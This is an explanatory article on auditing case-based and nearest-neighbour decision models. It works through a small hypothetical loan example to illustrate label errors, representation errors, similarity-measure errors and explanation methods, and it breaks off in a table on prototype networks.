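# Auditing and Correcting Case-Based Decision Models That Lack General Principles

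## What is a case-based decision model?

A case-based decision model is a computer program that answers a new question by comparing it with earlier questions whose answers are known. A bank might use one to decide on loans, or a hospital to suggest a diagnosis. The bank's program stores records of past applicants, or has been trained on them, and gives a new applicant roughly the answer that similar applicants got, without anyone writing down the conditions for deserving a loan.

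*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which Alhazen used it in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise what they see. Its mathematical study began only in 1951, with an unpublished report by Fix and Hodges. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given unlimited data, copying the nearest example produces at most twice the error rate of the best possible method. This bound on average error is less helpful to someone who suspects that a particular verdict is wrong, because the model contains no rule to check the verdict against.

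### Cases, similarity and votes

A *case* is a described situation together with the verdict that somebody gave on it. The *verdict* is the answer itself: approve or refuse, ill or healthy, permissible or impermissible. The *case base* is the set of cases on which a model draws, and the *similarity measure* is the function that scores how alike two situations are. Most similarity measures start from a distance, where a smaller number means a closer resemblance. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, give a basic form:

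$$d(q,x)=\sum_{f} w_f\,\delta(q_f,x_f)$$

Here $q$ is the new situation, $x$ is a stored one, and $f$ runs over the features that describe them. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the two on one feature (the plain difference for numbers; 0 or 1 for categories that match or don't), and $w_f$ is the weight of that feature. The more familiar straight-line or Euclidean distance squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root:

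$$d(q,x)=\sqrt{\sum_f (q_f-x_f)^2}$$

The choice of distance formula can change which case is nearest. Cunningham and Delany compare the distances from (1,1) to two other points, (5,1) and (4,4). Adding the horizontal and vertical gaps gives distances of 4 and 6, and measuring in a straight line gives 4 and 4.24, so (5,1) is nearer by both formulas. Cubing the gaps, adding the cubes and taking the cube root gives 4 and 3.78, which makes (4,4) nearer.

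Once the distances are known, the *k-nearest-neighbour* rule takes the $k$ closest cases and returns the verdict that most of them hold. Write $N_k(q)$ for those $k$ cases and $v_i$ for the verdict in case $i$:

$$\hat v(q)=\arg\max_{v}\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} \mathbf 1[v_i=v]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the verdicts match and 0 otherwise, so the sum just counts heads. A *similarity-weighted vote* gives closer cases a larger say:

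$$\text{Vote}(v)=\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} s(q,x_i)\,\mathbf 1[v_i=v]$$

Common choices for the weight $s$ are $1/d$ and $e^{-d}$. The first is undefined when a stored case is identical to the new situation, because $d$ is then zero. The model also needs a rule for ties. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) require $k$ to be odd so that a vote between two verdicts cannot split evenly, and they resolve ambiguity between equally distant cases in favour of the positive verdict.

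### Seven loans and three applicants

A hypothetical bank scores each applicant from 0 to 10 on income and on debt, and its case base holds seven past decisions. The last column of the table gives each past applicant's straight-line distance from a new applicant, N, who scores 7 on income and 1 on debt.

| Case | Income | Debt | Verdict on file | Distance from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | approved | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
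| B | 7 | 3 | approved | 2 |
| C | 6 | 2 | approved | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| D | 3 | 7 | refused | √52 ≈ 7.21 |
| E | 2 | 6 | refused | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| F | 4 | 8 | refused | √58 ≈ 7.62 |
| G | 7 | 2 | refused (clerical error) | 1 |

The bank's model copies the verdict of the single nearest case, so $k=1$. For N that case is G, which has the same income and a debt that differs by one point. A clerk entered G's refusal by mistake, so the model refuses N. With $k=3$ the neighbours would be G, A and C, and the model would approve N by two votes to one. Weighting each vote by $1/d$ also leads to approval, by about 1.41 to 1.

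The model refuses two more applicants, P and M, at every odd value of $k$ from 1 to 7. P has income 4 and debt 5. The nearest cases to P are D and E, both refusals at distance √5 ≈ 2.24, while the nearest approvals, B and C, are at √13 ≈ 3.61. M has income 3 and debt 7, the same scores as D, so the distance is zero and the model copies D's refusal. But M also has a guarantor, a person who has promised to repay the loan if M cannot, and the bank's record has no field for guarantors.

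A panel of experienced loan officers, reading the full files, would approve all three.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

Copying the verdict from the nearest past case is the simplest form of what artificial-intelligence researchers call case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as a four-step cycle. The system *retrieves* the most similar past case or cases, *reuses* their contents to propose a solution, *revises* the proposal after testing it, and *retains* whatever is likely to be useful next time by storing a new case or modifying old ones. In one of their examples, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan after remembering a company that was in similar trouble.

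When N goes through the cycle, the system retrieves G and reuses its refusal. A loan officer sees that the proposed refusal makes no sense and overturns it, so N enters the case base as an approval. If the bank skips the revise step but still retains its decisions, N enters as a refusal, and the next applicant with a good income and almost no debt has two bad precedents close by instead of one.

Aamodt and Plaza would class the loan model as "instance-based" rather than as a typical case-based reasoner. They expect a typical case to have some internal structure, which a row of feature values with a class attached lacks. They also expect a typical system to adapt old solutions to new circumstances and to have some general background knowledge, such as a model of anatomy in a medical system. Instance-based programs are related but more mechanical, and they make up for their lack of background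 knowledge with a large number of examples. For auditing, the difference is mostly one of degree, and the simpler kind of model has the advantage that a reader can do all the arithmetic.

Working from cases also has a philosophical rationale. Wittgenstein observed that ordinary concepts such as *chair* or *bird* cannot easily be defined by a list of necessary and sufficient features. One response is to represent the concept by its instances instead of a definition. If "creditworthy" is such a concept, the programmers didn't overlook the missing rule, since there may have been no short rule to write.

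### The same idea as a theory of choice

Economists have a version of their own. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose that people facing an uncertain choice favour acts that turned out well in similar situations. A case in their theory is a triple $(q,a,r)$: a problem $q$, the act $a$ that the person chose, and the result $r$. Facing a new problem $p$ with a memory $M$ of such cases, the person ranks each act by

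$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two problems and $u$ is the utility, or value, of the result. The sum for an act includes only the cases in which the person chose that very act. Zero utility marks the aspiration level, a result that leaves the person neither pleased nor disappointed, and an untried act scores zero by default.

Scoring untried acts at zero by default causes trouble, as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) acknowledge in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*. Someone who has owned a house in a neighbourhood knows something about the house for sale next door, yet the original formula gives that house a score of zero, the same as a house in a part of town she has never seen. Gilboa and Schmeidler fix this by comparing whole pairs of problem and act, replacing $s(p,q)$ with $s((p,a),(q,b))$ and summing over all remembered acts $b$.

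The formula resembles a similarity-weighted vote, except that it adds up the results of past decisions rather than the verdicts the classifier counts. Suppose that A, B and C all repaid their loans, that a repaid loan is worth +1 and that a refusal is worth 0. Refusing then scores zero for every applicant, and approving scores above zero for anyone who resembles A, B or C even slightly. G's clerical error does no harm, since a refusal with no result adds nothing to the score, and N gets the loan. So does every other applicant, however deep in debt, because the bank's memory contains no loan that went bad. A model that learns from results needs both good and bad ones, and a cautious lender has few bad results.

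### Where the cases go

Case-based models differ in what they keep of the original cases once they are running, and this determines how much an auditor can inspect.

A nearest-neighbour classifier must keep its training examples in memory at run time, which is why, as Cunningham and Delany note, the technique is sometimes called "memory-based" classification. It is also called "case-based" classification because its decisions rest directly on those examples. Anyone who wants to know why the model refused N can look up G.

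Other models learn *prototypes*, examples that each stand for a group of cases. The standard example is ProtoPNet, an image classifier described in *This looks like what?* (2025). A neural network first turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. A second layer scores every patch against every prototype and keeps only the best score for each prototype. A final linear layer uses weighted sums of those scores to choose a class. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image, so that a person can look at it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes prototypes of this general kind as anchor points in a latent space, the numerical representation that the network learns for its inputs. Because a patch is only part of a case, *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey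 of medical imaging, calls patch prototypes "part-based" and reserves "case-based" for prototypes that lead back to a whole patient example.

A model can also keep its cases and learn the similarity measure. Chen and Shah point out that random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, amount to weighted nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance.

An ordinary neural network retains its training examples only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a small network that classifies descriptions of killing or letting die as permissible or impermissible. It has 24 hidden units, so its internal state for any description is a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others, without giving it information about which cases were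 alike. Learning the verdicts still produced a similarity space as a by-product, with permissible and impermissible cases on opposite sides of its main axis. Whether such networks really decide by resemblance is a separate question, but there is certainly no G to look up in them.

### What the model lacks

Moral philosophers distinguish two kinds of general claim that could support a verdict. A *total standard* is a rule without exceptions that settles the verdict once the facts are known. Guarini's example is "Killing is wrong", read strictly. If Jack killed Jill, he did wrong, whatever the other facts. A *contributory standard* says only that a feature counts for or against a verdict, and other features can outweigh it. On this reading of "Killing is wrong", Jill could kill Jack in self-defence and do nothing wrong. The bank's total standard might be "Refuse anyone whose debt score is 6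 or more", and its contributory standard "Debt counts against approval".

The loan model states neither. It is a rule in a thin sense, since its procedure fixes a verdict for every possible pair of scores. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports wide agreement, in a parallel dispute, that a function from facts to verdicts is not by itself a principle. Such a function may be an enormous list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and it explains nothing. "Refuse whoever is closest to D, E, F or G" is a function of this kind. If the bank adopted the procedure as its standard, the refusal of N would be correct by definition, leaving nothing to audit.

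These models also contain general commitments. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, warn that much knowledge of the subject can be in the similarity measure, where a novice will not see it. In their two-feature example, giving one feature more weight stretches its axis and makes a different stored case the nearest. A weight on debt is a general opinion about how much debt matters, even if nobody has put it into words.

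A model that only adds up similarities can easily represent considerations that outweigh one another, but it cannot represent an absolute standard such as "never vote for an embezzler." *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) considers a voter who remembers many cases of good work by a politician and one conviction for embezzlement. A voter who puts integrity before everything else will reject this politician however long the record of good work grows. One of the axioms behind the paper's formula excludes that voter, because it requires that enough repetitions of the good cases eventually outweigh the bad one.

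### Reference verdicts

Because the model contains no standard, an auditor needs an external one. Auditors usually use a *reference verdict*, which is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct for a test case. They count the model's verdict as an error if it differs from the reference verdict.

The easiest source of answers to check the model against is a set of past decisions that the developers kept out of the case base. Statistical theory defines error in a similar way. In Chen and Shah's set-up, the labels come from a random process, the best possible classifier picks the likelier label in each situation, and an error is a mismatch with the label that actually occurs. This works for forecasting but can badly mislead an audit. If the bank's officers have always undervalued guarantors, the best classifier in this sense reproduces their habit, and a test against the held-out decisions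 will count that habit as correct.

Aamodt and Plaza's revise step suggests two better sources, since the system tests its proposal either in the real world or with a teacher. A bank sees real-world results only for the loans it makes, so if it refuses N, it will never learn whether N would have repaid. Guarini's cases have no such results, and he chose the training verdicts without taking a stand on the moral questions behind them.

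The teacher is often a panel of people who know the subject and have time to think. Panels are slow, and their members disagree. They can also reach a considered judgment on a case without agreeing on any rule that would produce it. Moral particularists, who deny that morality rests on principles, don't consider this a problem. A panel may also have information that the model lacks. The loan officers approve M because they have read about the guarantor, but the model received only a 3 and a 7.

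## What kinds of error can such a model make?

The panel would overturn the model's verdicts on N, P and M, but the three refusals have different causes, so a repair that works for one applicant can fail for another. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, sorts the possible causes into four types. He imagines a teacher who knows the right verdict on any situation and teaches a machine by supplying labelled examples and features. In the bank's audit, the panel plays the teacher's role.

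### Meek's four types

Write $c^*$ for the function that gives the right verdict on every situation, and $c$ for the classifier that the learning algorithm produces from the case base and the recorded features. A prediction error is any situation $x$ for which $c(x)\neq c^*(x)$. The types are:

- *Mislabelling error*: a stored case has a verdict that differs from $c^*$.
- *Representation error*: no function that the algorithm could learn from these features gives the right verdict on every stored case.
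- *Learner error*: such a function exists, but the algorithm returns a different one.
- *Boundary error*: the model is wrong about a new situation, and adding that situation to the case base with its right verdict puts the model right.

When the error concerns a new situation, Meek first adds the situation, correctly labelled, to the case base, then applies the definitions of representation and learner error. A representation error can come from a missing feature, which he calls feature blindness, or from an algorithm that is too limited. For instance, a classifier that draws one straight line can't learn "one or the other but not both".

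The following argument shows that every error involves at least one of these types, though it doesn't rule out several at once. Suppose the model is wrong about a stored case. If any stored verdict is wrong, there is a mislabelling error. If they are all right, either some learnable function fits the whole case base and the algorithm failed to find it (a learner error), or no learnable function does (a representation error). Now suppose the model is right about every stored case but wrong about a new situation, and is retrained with that situation and its right verdict added. If the new model fits the enlarged case base, the error was a boundary error. If not, the new model is wrong about a stored case, and the argument for stored cases applies.

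A one-nearest-neighbour model never makes learner errors. Given a stored case, it finds that case itself, at distance zero, and returns the recorded verdict. It can return the wrong verdict only if two stored cases have identical features but different verdicts, and no function of those features could match both.

This guarantee doesn't hold when $k$ is larger than 1. Suppose the bank corrects G's verdict and sets $k=7$. The model then counts the whole case base for every applicant, finds four approvals and three refusals, and approves everybody, including D, E and F, whose debt scores are 6 to 8. These are learner errors, because the right verdicts are on file and the features can separate the cases. But a model free of learner errors isn't always more accurate, as N's refusal at $k=1$ and approval at $k=3$ showed.

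### Diagnosing N, P and M

The model refuses N because G is mislabelled, and relabelling G as an approval repairs the error. Adding N to the case base as an approval would also repair N, so N also fits the letter of Meek's definition of a boundary error. But this would leave G in place, and the model would refuse the next applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 2. An auditor who tries the boundary test first will see it succeed and may never look at G.

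P's nearest cases, D and E, are correctly labelled as refusals, but the bank has no approval on file that is close enough to P. Adding P with the panel's verdict places an approval at distance zero and leaves the verdicts on the seven stored cases unchanged, though it may affect other new applicants. So P is a boundary error when $k=1$. With $k=3$, the added case would lose to D and E by two votes to one, and P would be a learner error by Meek's definitions. The type of error depends on the case base, the features and the algorithm together, so changing $k$ can change the diagnosis.

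M has the same recorded scores as D but deserves a different verdict. A function of income and debt returns one answer for the pair (3, 7), so it must be wrong about either D or M, whatever the value of $k$ and however many cases the bank collects. This is a representation error. To correct it, the bank needs both a field for guarantors and at least one approved case with a guarantor, which could be M. If none of the seven past applicants had a guarantor, the new field alone adds the same amount to M's squared distance from each of them, so D remains the nearest case and the model still refuses M, whatever weight the bank puts on the field.

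### Why the diagnosis needs a person

Suppose the panel's approval of M enters the old case base before anyone has thought of guarantors. The file now has two rows with an income of 3 and a debt of 7, one refused and one approved. A clerk may have made a mistake, as with G, or the applicants may differ in some way that the bank doesn't record. Either explanation would produce the same table, so no program that reads only the table can determine which is correct. Meek makes the point with two objects labelled 1 and 0. Either both should be labelled 1 and one label is wrong, or some feature that nobody has supplied yet distinguishes them.

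The two problems also occur together in practice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found that annotators were about nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous texts than clear ones. It inferred ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves, which may inflate the figure.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It distinguishes *error*, where the annotator didn't follow instructions, *impossibility*, where the data don't contain enough information to settle the label, and *ambiguity*, where the instructions give too little guidance to settle it. Retraining the clerk might prevent another case like G, but it wouldn't help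 with M, where the bank has to change what it records, or with a dispute that arose because the lending manual never mentioned guarantors.

Since a person has to decide, Meek tries to give them as little as possible to read. An *invalidation set* is a smallest set of labelled cases that still contains a prediction error. For a one-nearest-neighbour model, it has at most two cases, because the model can fail to fit correctly labelled cases only if two of them have the same features but different verdicts. Here the two are D and M, and a loan officer with both full files would soon notice the guarantor. For a consistent linear classifier (one that fits the case base whenever a straight boundary can), the limit is the number of features plus two, which is four for this bank.

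Meek builds this into a teaching procedure. Whenever the retrained model fails to reproduce the labels, the teacher inspects an invalidation set and either corrects a label or adds a feature. The procedure would miss G, even though G alone is an invalidation set, because the one-nearest-neighbour model reproduces G's refusal, so the teacher never inspects it.

### Searching for wrong labels

To find a case like G, the auditor has to hide each case from the model while testing it. With $k=3$, this flags only G among the seven loans, because G's three nearest neighbours, A, B and C, are all approvals, while every other stored verdict matches the majority of its three neighbours. With $k=1$, the same test would also flag A, B and C, because G is the nearest neighbour of each.

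Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, develop this idea into a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. The auditor first splits the data and has each part scored by a model trained on the others, so that no model scores a case it was trained on. Each class $j$ then gets its own threshold, the average probability that the models give to $j$ on the set $X_j$ of cases labelled $j$:

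$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

If a case is labelled $i$ but the model's probability for another class $j$ reaches that class's threshold $t_j$, the method counts the case as labelled $i$ but probably $j$. When several classes reach their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. The table of these counts, called the *confident joint*, gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which classes are mistaken for which. Using a separate threshold for each class prevents all the doubtful cases from being assigned to a class about which the model is overconfident.

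There are few enough loans to do this by hand, using the share of a loan's three nearest other cases that have a given label as the probability of that label. A, B and C each get ⅔ for approval, so the approval threshold is ⅔. D, E and F each get ⅔ for refusal and G gets 0, so the refusal threshold is ½. The method flags only G, which has a probability of 1 for approval but is labeled refused. The estimated error rate is one in seven, which is correct.

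The method would also flag the panel's corrections, because it can't distinguish an unusual case with the right label from an ordinary case with the wrong one. If the bank adds M as an approval, M's three nearest neighbours are D, E and F, so the method proposes changing M back to a refusal. The same happens to P.

Human checks of real flags support this. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known test sets and showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers upheld 51% of the flags. The false alarms included a correctly labelled photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. Confirmed errors made up an average of 3.3% of labels, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten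 digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). These error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the method did not flag.

Confident learning, which compares a model's outputs with the labels, can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review in which seven student annotators spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in a standard collection of scanned documents and found about 10.5% of them wrong. In the test portion, the reviewers found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, and found less than a quarter of the bad labels. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest. The errors were systematic. For example, 84% of the documents that the reviewers moved out of the "letter" category were really memos. A model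 trained on such labels learns to call memos letters, so its output matches the wrong label and the error isn't flagged.

A neural network trained for long enough fits its wrong labels, in much the same way that the one-nearest-neighbour model copies G's label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using a set of small photographs, 39% of which human annotators had labelled wrongly. After 40 passes through the data, the network's predictions disagreed with only 0.6% of the labels. A vote among each image's ten nearest neighbours, with distance measured inside the network, gave an estimated label error rate of 9%.

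Their own method uses the gradient $g_i(y)$, the list of weight changes that would make the network fit example $i$ better under label $y$. Fitting a label shrinks the gradient but leaves its pattern, so Li and colleagues divide out the size:

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

The gradient method compares an example's gradient pattern with the average pattern for each class, relabels the example as the closest other class, and flags it if the new label fits better. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern unlike that of either class until the auditor relabels it "cat". On the same photographs, the method flagged 28.9% of the labels, and 97% of its flags were right. Confident learning, which required training four more models, came closer to the true number of errors on average but raised more false alarms. Confusions between similar classes remained hard to detect. On a dataset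 with 100 classes, the gradient method caught 28% of the human errors within a group of related classes and 54% of those between groups.

An auditor can also start from the wrong verdict. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) flip training labels and work out whether the verdict would change. Flipping one label at a time often isn't enough. In their example, a script has labelled all five cars in the training set as animals, and correcting any single car makes no difference. They score each label by how often flipping it changes the verdict across many alternative labellings of the rest. A high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. For example, flipping both D and E would get P approved, but D and E were both rightly refused.

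If the bank only wants to know how many labels are wrong, people can check a random sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applied a sampling audit to about 301,000 words from a news dataset with a true error rate of 1.20%, and the audit reached its target after a median of 281 checks. Random sampling doesn't depend on a model that may have learned the errors, but it finds only the bad labels in the sample.

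### When the similarity measure is wrong

Meek's types include no separate category for errors in the similarity measure, which practitioners often have to repair. Suppose the bank corrects G and then adds the branch number to the distance formula. A, B, C and G applied at branch 10, while D, E, F and N applied at branch 40. N is now about 30 units from G and only 7.07 from E, so the model refuses N because it applied at branch 40. Formally this is a boundary error, since adding N as an approval would repair it. But the case base already had a good precedent for N, and deleting the branch number is enough to make the model use it again.

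Even a relevant feature can have too much influence if its numbers are large. An example in the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, *Importance of Feature Scaling*, classifies wines by their hue (about 1 to 10) and their content of the amino acid proline (up to about 1,000). Proline almost entirely determines which wines are neighbours until the programmer puts both features on a common scale. But rescaling also gives more influence to small-scale features that are mostly noise. Another option is to weight each feature by how well it separates the classes, which raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by around 10% on gene-expression data in *On pattern classification with weighted dimensions* (2025).

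A trained network has no list of weights that an auditor could check for a branch number. Larson and Leach found a similar problem with the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on the scanned pages. A classifier given only features of the codes could name the type of document 69% of the time, and removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. The test set had the same stamps as the training set, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

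### When no case is close

A nearest-neighbour model always finds a nearest case, however distant it is. For an applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 10, the model's output is a refusal, but the closest loan, F, is at a distance of 6.32, whereas every stored case has a neighbour within 1.42. The refusal may be right, but the case base offers little support for it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 that classifies an 8 as a 3. Displaying the nearest 3s beside the 8 shows how poorly they match, and the 8 is actually closer to the 2s in the network's internal space. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes a classifier that instead abstains when the distance from the input to the nearest case of the predicted class is extreme for that class.

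Distance from the training data is only a warning sign, however. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a task governed by a repeating pattern, in which the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. A nearest-neighbour distance detector abstained on all of them. The answerable queries were, on average, farther away than the unanswerable ones.

Collecting more cases fills the gaps, but slowly when there are many features. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh (1990), in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, showed that under a smoothness condition the error rate with $M$ cases and $n$ features is approximately

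$$P_M\approx P_\infty+\frac{a}{M^{2/n}}$$

where $a$ depends on the problem and $P_\infty$ is the error rate with unlimited cases. Halving the second term takes twice as many cases with two features and 1,024 times as many with twenty. No number of cases reduces $P_\infty$, which reflects applicants like D and M who look the same on file and deserve different verdicts.

### Telling the errors apart

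Because adding a case can hide a bad label or a bad distance formula, an auditor should check those before diagnosing a boundary error.

| Error | Symptom | Check that separates it | Candidate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling (G, and through it N) | The verdict depends on a case that its own neighbours contradict | A person reads the full file and finds the stored verdict wrong | Relabel or remove the case |
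| Representation (M) | Cases with the same recorded features deserve different verdicts | A person confirms both verdicts and identifies a missing fact | Record the new feature and add cases that have it |
| Learner (D, E and F at $k=7$) | The model contradicts correctly labelled stored cases | The same cases and features give the right verdicts at $k=1$ | Lower $k$ or give closer cases more weight |
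| Similarity measure (N, with branch numbers) | The nearest cases are alike in a respect that doesn't matter | Removing or rescaling one feature changes the verdict | Remove, rescale or reweight the feature |
| Coverage (income 10, debt 10) | Even the nearest case is unusually far away | The distance is large compared with distances between stored cases | Refer the applicant to a person and collect cases of that kind |
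| Boundary (P at $k=1$) | The nearest cases have the right labels but the wrong verdict for this applicant | Labels and distances pass inspection, and adding the applicant repairs the error | Add the applicant and others like it |

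## What do the nearest cases and prototypes explain?

A bank that refuses N can at least show N the file on G, so people often say that nearest-neighbour models are self-explanatory. Nugent and Cunningham list three advantages of showing past cases instead of rules: the cases really happened, the explanation keeps the same simple form however complicated the model is, and people find analogies natural. This works very well for N, because a loan officer who sees an income of 7 and a debt of 2 marked "refused" will suspect the file immediately.

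Showing the nearest cases works less well for P. Those cases are D and E, both rightly refused, and the officer has to work out whether P resembles them in income, debt or both, and how different P would have to be to get the loan. That takes a minute with two features, but Barceló and colleagues point out that a single neighbour with hundreds of features may be too complex for anyone to interpret, so they study explanations that pick out features instead.

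### Which features made the difference?

A *sufficient reason* for a verdict is a set of features whose values guarantee that verdict, whatever the other features are. If $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the situation, a set $X$ of features is a sufficient reason when

$$f(y)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } y \text{ such that } y_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in X$$

A *counterfactual explanation* for a situation $x$ is a situation $y$ that gets the other verdict, so $f(y)\neq f(x)$. The most useful one is the closest to $x$.

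For the earlier applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 10, debt alone is a sufficient reason, because no income on the bank's scale would bring an approved case closer than F. P's closest counterfactual has an income of 4.5 and a debt of 4.5, where B, C, D and E are all equally far away and the tie goes to approval. So P missed the loan by half a point on each score, which isn't apparent from looking at D and E. M's closest counterfactual has an income of 5 and a debt of 5, but it can't include the unrecorded guarantor.

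N's counterfactuals are the strangest. With a debt of 1, the model would approve N at an income of 8, where A is the nearest case, but also at an income of 6, where C is nearest. It would also approve N with the same income and a debt of 3. If an applicant can get a loan by earning less or owing more, something is wrong with the case base, and the auditor can tell this without a panel's verdict on N. But this inference depends on a contributory standard that income counts for approval and debt counts against it.

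Barceló and colleagues give an example with more features. A one-nearest-neighbour model stores black-and-white, 784-pixel images of handwritten 4s and 9s. It correctly classifies a new image as a 4 because the nearest stored image is a 4. The closest counterfactual changes 13 pixels, after which the nearest stored image is a 9. Those 13 pixels show the structural differences between this 4 and a 9, whereas someone shown only the neighbour would have to compare two whole images.

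### How hard are these explanations to compute?

The answer depends on the distance formula, on $k$, and on what "small" means for a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. In one of the paper's examples, with three yes-or-no features, the first two together are a minimal sufficient reason and so is the third alone, but only the third is minimum.

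In the table, "tractable" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. "Hard" means that the problem is NP-hard or coNP-hard, and no known method is tractable in every instance.

| Task | Straight-line distance | Sum of the gaps | Number of mismatches (yes-or-no features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest counterfactual | Tractable for any fixed $k$ | Hard | Hard |
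| Check a proposed sufficient reason, or find a minimal one | Tractable for any fixed $k$ | Tractable for $k=1$, hard for $k\geq 3$ | Tractable for $k=1$, hard for $k\geq 3$ |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Straight-line distance is easier because the boundary between the points closer to one case and the points closer to another is flat. The region where the model approves is therefore made up of flat-sided blocks, and standard optimisation methods can find the closest point in each. The number of blocks grows steeply with $k$, so the result for "any fixed $k$" is practical only when $k$ is small.

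The other two distances allow a shortcut when $k=1$. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, the auditor takes each stored case with the opposite verdict and overwrites those features with the applicant's values. If the model gives all these hybrids the applicant's verdict, the reason is sufficient. To test whether N's debt alone explains the refusal, the auditor changes A's debt to N's value, 1. The model approves this hybrid, so debt alone isn't a sufficient reason.

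These hardness results concern the worst case and don't prevent an audit. For $k=1$, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations on a laptop with general-purpose solvers. They report times under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, though their discussion of the experiments mentions at most a thousand points. That is fast enough to investigate individual complaints. They ran no experiments with $k=3$, where checking a reason becomes hard for two of the three distances. An auditor who receives a "sufficient reason" from such a model may be unable to confirm it, although one counterexample would refute it. A small case base doesn't necessarily help, since finding the closest counterfactual is hard even with one approval and one refusal when distance is the sum of the gaps. If two distance formulas are about equally accurate, ease of auditing is a good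 reason to prefer the straight-line one.

### Cases that decided and cases that only look similar

The nearest case may not be the best one to show. Nugent and Cunningham describe work by Doyle and colleagues, who argue that a case between the applicant and the decision boundary is more convincing. For a refused applicant, this means somebody slightly better off whom the bank also refused. P has no such precedent apart from the mislabelled G. D, E and F all have more debt than P and no more income, so the bank has never rightly refused anyone as well off as P. (Models of legal precedent build whole arguments from comparisons like this, as a later section describes.)

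The cases that a nearest-neighbour model displays are the ones that determined its verdict. Nugent and Cunningham also retrieve cases to explain models that work in other ways. Their program makes small changes to the applicant's features, records the black box's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. It then uses the coefficients as feature weights when it searches the training data for a similar case. The retrieved case resembles the applicant in the features that most affect the black box's output for similar applicants, but the black box may never have compared the two.

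Dodge (2022), in *Position*, objects to this practice because an explanation that cites similar cases implies that the classifier works by comparing cases, and the explanation is unsound if it doesn't. Such an explanation can also contradict itself. In an earlier study of a model that predicted reoffending, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the model predicted. In such a case, a user could read that the model predicts a person will reoffend but that most people with identical features did not.

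### How a prototype network scores an image

Prototype networks are an attempt to avoid that objection by making the comparison part of the computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the image classifier described earlier, which chooses a class by a weighted sum of similarity scores between image patches and prototypes. Their model for 200 species of bird divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with 128 to 512 numbers per patch, and has ten prototypes for each species. The score for a prototype $p$ depends on its squared distance from the closest patch $z$:

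$$s_p=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and the wing scores 4.392 against a prototype wing. The user sees both pairs of patches with their scores. Training moves patches closer to prototypes of the right species and farther from the others. The resulting networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and some were more accurate.

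The network does use these comparisons to classify the bird, as Chen and colleagues stress, and this answers Dodge's objection about soundness. But a sound display can still leave out comparisons that decided the classification.

### Same prototype, different verdict

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. The prototypes' names are only for the reader, since the network doesn't name them.

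| Prototype | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
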